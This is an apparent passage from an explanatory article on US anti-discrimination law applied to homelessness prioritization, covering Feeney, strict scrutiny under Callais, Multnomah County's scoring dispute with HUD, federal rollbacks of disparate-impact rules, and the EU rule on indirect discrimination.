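Feeney sued under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, and a three-judge federal court twice ruled in her favor. The court accepted that the legislature had not set out to exclude women, but at first held that the effect on them was so severe that the state had to use a milder preference. After the Supreme Court told it to reconsider, the court held that the effect was so inevitable that it could not have been unintended.

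The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. Justice Potter Stewart, who wrote the opinion, first concluded that "veteran" was not a disguised category for men, because the law also put a great many men at a disadvantage. Men made up 57 percent of the people the state hired for these jobs between 1963 and 1973, and 54 percent of those men were veterans. These figures imply that about 38 percent of the nonveterans hired were men.

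Stewart then considered whether the legislature had wanted to hurt women. The legislators must have foreseen the law's effect, but Stewart held that the law violated the Constitution only if they chose it at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," its adverse effects. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that when an effect is this lopsided and foreseeable, the state should have to prove that sex played no part in its choice.

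Under this rule, a constitutional claim of racial discrimination would probably fail against a county that gives veterans extra points or reserves beds for them. A Black client would need evidence that officials adopted the preference in order to exclude Black people. Nationally, veterans are only slightly more common among white than among Black homeless individuals, a far smaller difference than the one between men and women in *Feeney*. In Allegheny County, a larger share of Black clients than of white clients are veterans, so the preference does not put Black clients at a disadvantage as a group.

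A claim under the Fair Housing Act would not require evidence of motive, and it could be brought against a private landlord as well as a county. Feeney had no comparable option. Title VII leaves in place laws that give veterans special rights or preferences, and both sides assumed that this ruled out a claim under that statute. A housing agency cannot rely on that exemption, which is part of the employment statute. The agency would have to justify its preference if someone showed that it caused a large enough racial gap.

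The Constitution and civil rights statutes treat unequal effects differently because they have different aims. Stewart wrote that the Fourteenth Amendment "guarantees equal laws, not equal results" and that legislators should weigh a law's effects. Congress weighed such effects when it passed civil rights statutes, and it can prohibit some effects that the Constitution allows.

### When can an agency use race openly?

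An agency that explicitly considers race has a much harder time defending its policy in court than one that uses neutral criteria. A government that treats people differently by race must pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a policy narrowly tailored to serve it. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court applied this test and struck down admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that considered each applicant's race.

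*Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about voting districts, repeats that the Court's precedents had accepted only two interests as justifying government use of race. They are preventing imminent and serious danger in prisons and remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. *Callais* adds compliance with the Voting Rights Act, but interprets that law narrowly. A general wish to close a gap in housing rates is not one of these interests, so a county that set a lower cutoff for Black clients would probably lose in court. A county with a proven record of its own discrimination might be able to defend a narrow remedy.

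The law is less clear when developers use race to build a model but not to score people, as in Pope and Sydnor's method. No client's score depends on their own race, but *Callais* describes letting race "play any part in government decisionmaking" as a departure from the usual rule. Neither decision concerned a statistical model. Recording race to measure a gap is easier to defend, because it does not change anyone's place on a waiting list.

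### Neutral criteria chosen for their racial effect

Suppose a county gives more points for jail stays in order to move Black clients up the list. The rule doesn't mention race, but critics say *Feeney* prohibits it, since the county acted "because of" race. Defenders reply that *Feeney* concerned a purpose to harm a group, and that wanting to include more people is different. If the county instead chose the points because jail stays predict harm, and merely expected the racial effect, *Feeney* allows the rule.

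A federal appeals court considered a similar dispute in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023). A selective public high school in Virginia had dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for top students from each middle school, partly to make its classes more diverse. The Asian American share of offers fell from about 73 to 54 percent. The court upheld the policy, finding no intent to discriminate against Asian American applicants and noting that they were still more successful than applicants overall. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas dissented.

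### Multnomah County's points for "culturally specific services"

A similar dispute arose in homelessness services in 2026. Multnomah County, Oregon, which contains most of Portland, had replaced the VI-SPDAT in 2024 with its own points-based survey, the Multnomah Services and Screening Tool. The county's *Guide to Conducting the Coordinated Access Tools* (2025) says the new tools help prioritize households with the highest barriers to housing and those "most over-represented" among local homeless people. Households that score above a threshold join a pool from which the county makes referrals. The threshold depends on how much housing the county expects to have, according to its *Priority Pool FAQ* (2026).

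Craig Trainor, HUD's assistant secretary for fair housing, opened an investigation in May. In his letter, *Secretary-Initiated Investigation of the Multnomah County Homeless Services Department* (Trainor, 2026), he objects to two scoring items worth four points together. One gave points to applicants who wanted "culturally specific services", and the other gave points to those whose first language was not English. He called both items "apparent proxies for race and national origin". A disability, a lack of income and a year of homelessness earned one point each.

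An applicant had already sued. American Alliance for Equal Rights' *Verified Second Amended Class-Action Complaint* (2026) says that Michele Mei, a white woman with a neurological disability, scored 17 in 2024, when the cutoff was around 19, and that the two points for culturally specific services would have qualified her. It also alleges that when Mei later expressed interest in these services, she received no points because she is white, and that a worker at a nonprofit handling applications told her the county wanted to help only people of color "at this time".

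These allegations are unproven, but the law would treat them differently. If everyone who asked for culturally specific services got the points, the criterion was neutral on its face, and its constitutionality would depend on why the county chose it. If staff gave the points only to applicants of color, the county was classifying people by race, and the practice would have to pass strict scrutiny.

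Trainor quotes a county document as saying that the tool is "designed to prioritize" households of color. The Post Millennial's *Oregon county prioritizes BIPOC and LGBTQIA2S+ for homeless services* quotes more of the sentence, which also lists people with disabilities and households with the highest barriers to housing. A court could read the sentence as evidence that the county had a racial purpose, or that it was trying more broadly to reach people whom the old system had missed.

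The county changed its scoring before any court ruled. Sibarium (2026) reports in *Portland-Area County Scraps Race-Based Homeless Policy Amid Legal Threats* that it dropped points related to race and sexual orientation in September. A county spokeswoman said the change was meant to comply with "shifting guidance and legal interpretation from the federal government". The county signed an agreement with HUD in October. It denied wrongdoing, and HUD made no finding of discrimination. Megaw (2026) reports in *Multnomah County Agrees to Change Housing Rules HUD Says Could Favor Applicants* that the county had seven days to remove the points for culturally specific services, and 30 days after introducing the revised tool to reassess households still awaiting an eligibility decision. Sibarium (2026) reports in *Portland-Area County To Eliminate All Race-Based Housing Programs as Part of Agreement*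 that Mei's lawsuit was still pending in October.

Under the agreement, the county can still ask about language, but it must replace "English as a second language" with a question about "language barriers". A fluent English speaker who grew up speaking Spanish would have earned points under the old wording but probably not under the new one, while someone who cannot read a lease in English would still earn points. The new question measures need more directly and is less closely tied to national origin. It may still affect groups differently, but the county can justify it more easily.

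### What federal agencies had changed by December 2026

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Taft's *Executive Order 14281*. Under the order, agencies are to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and the attorney general is to consider whether federal authority overrides state laws that allow them, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

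In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination by recipients of federal funds. In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act and leaving questions of disparate impact to the courts. In August, HUD (2026) proposed removing disparate impact from its Title VI rules too, with comments due in early October.

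Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule ended the "effects test" for lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act on July 21, 2026. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the rule, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports that opponents have asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down.

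| Law | Who must obey it | Can an unintended effect violate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Protection Clause | Governments | No |
| Title VI | Recipients of federal funds | Not in private lawsuits; the Justice Department has dropped its rules on effects, and HUD has proposed to |
| Fair Housing Act | Public and private housing providers | Yes, if the practice is unjustified; HUD has proposed removing its regulations |
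| Title VII | Employers | Yes, if the practice is unjustified |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders | No, under the 2026 rule that opponents are challenging |
| State civil rights laws | Varies by state | Often |

The changes to Title VI matter because only federal agencies could enforce its rules on unequal effects. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. Under the Fair Housing Act, a homeless client can still sue over unequal effects without HUD's help, although few could afford the data and expert analysis that such a case needs.

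*Callais* may eventually weaken that right. The Court held, six to three, that a redistricting claim under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act requires a strong inference of intentional discrimination. It reasoned that the Fifteenth Amendment bars only purposeful discrimination, so Congress cannot enforce it by prohibiting mere disparate impact. The decision does not overrule *Inclusive Communities*, which interprets a different statute, but opponents of disparate-impact law can use its reasoning to ask the Court to reconsider that case.

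In *Callais*, the Court also reasoned that computers now make it easy to find a map that meets all of a state's legitimate goals and has greater racial balance, if one exists. People who challenge a map must therefore produce such an alternative, and they may not use race as a criterion in drawing it. If courts applied the same rule to the third step of a housing claim, a plaintiff would have to find a less discriminatory model without using race to build it, which might rule out Pope and Sydnor's method.

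### The case for and against disparate-impact law

HUD argues in its August notice that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, as the Supreme Court said in *Sandoval*, so an agency's rules cannot prohibit more. It also argues that agencies and landlords who fear lawsuits over unequal outcomes will start to balance outcomes by race, which the Constitution forbids. HUD adds that the rules create confusion and compliance costs.

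Fourteen state attorneys general replied in September 2026. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, argues that disparate-impact law covers only unjustified effects and can expose well-disguised intentional discrimination. It also says that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite laws passed by Congress. Oregon's attorney general joined the guidance, but Pennsylvania's did not.

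HUD's legal argument is strong for Title VI, because agencies wrote the rules on unequal effects and can amend them. The argument does not extend to the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress itself allowed disparate-impact claims under that law.

HUD's practical argument has some force, because an agency cannot find a racial gap without looking at race, and adjusting the results is the easiest way to remove one. But the law does not require equal results, and an agency can often narrow a gap by measuring need better. Counting years of smoking did this in the lung cancer study, and Multnomah County's new language question may do the same.

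### The European rule

Disparate impact is called indirect discrimination in European Union law, and a 2000 directive prohibits it in housing. A neutral rule that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. As in a US disparate-impact claim, the claimant does not have to prove intent.

In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), an electricity company had mounted its meters at least six meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where it said tampering was common, and at about 1.7 meters elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination if the company chose the height for reasons related to ethnic origin. If not, the practice could still be unlawful unless the company showed that it needed the high meters and that they did not burden residents excessively. The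 court left the final decision to a Bulgarian judge.

A similar European rule covers sex discrimination at work, and *Feeney* might have ended differently under it. Massachusetts would have had to show that it needed to rank every veteran who passed above every other applicant. That would have been difficult, because the federal government and about 41 states gave veterans only a few extra points on the exam.
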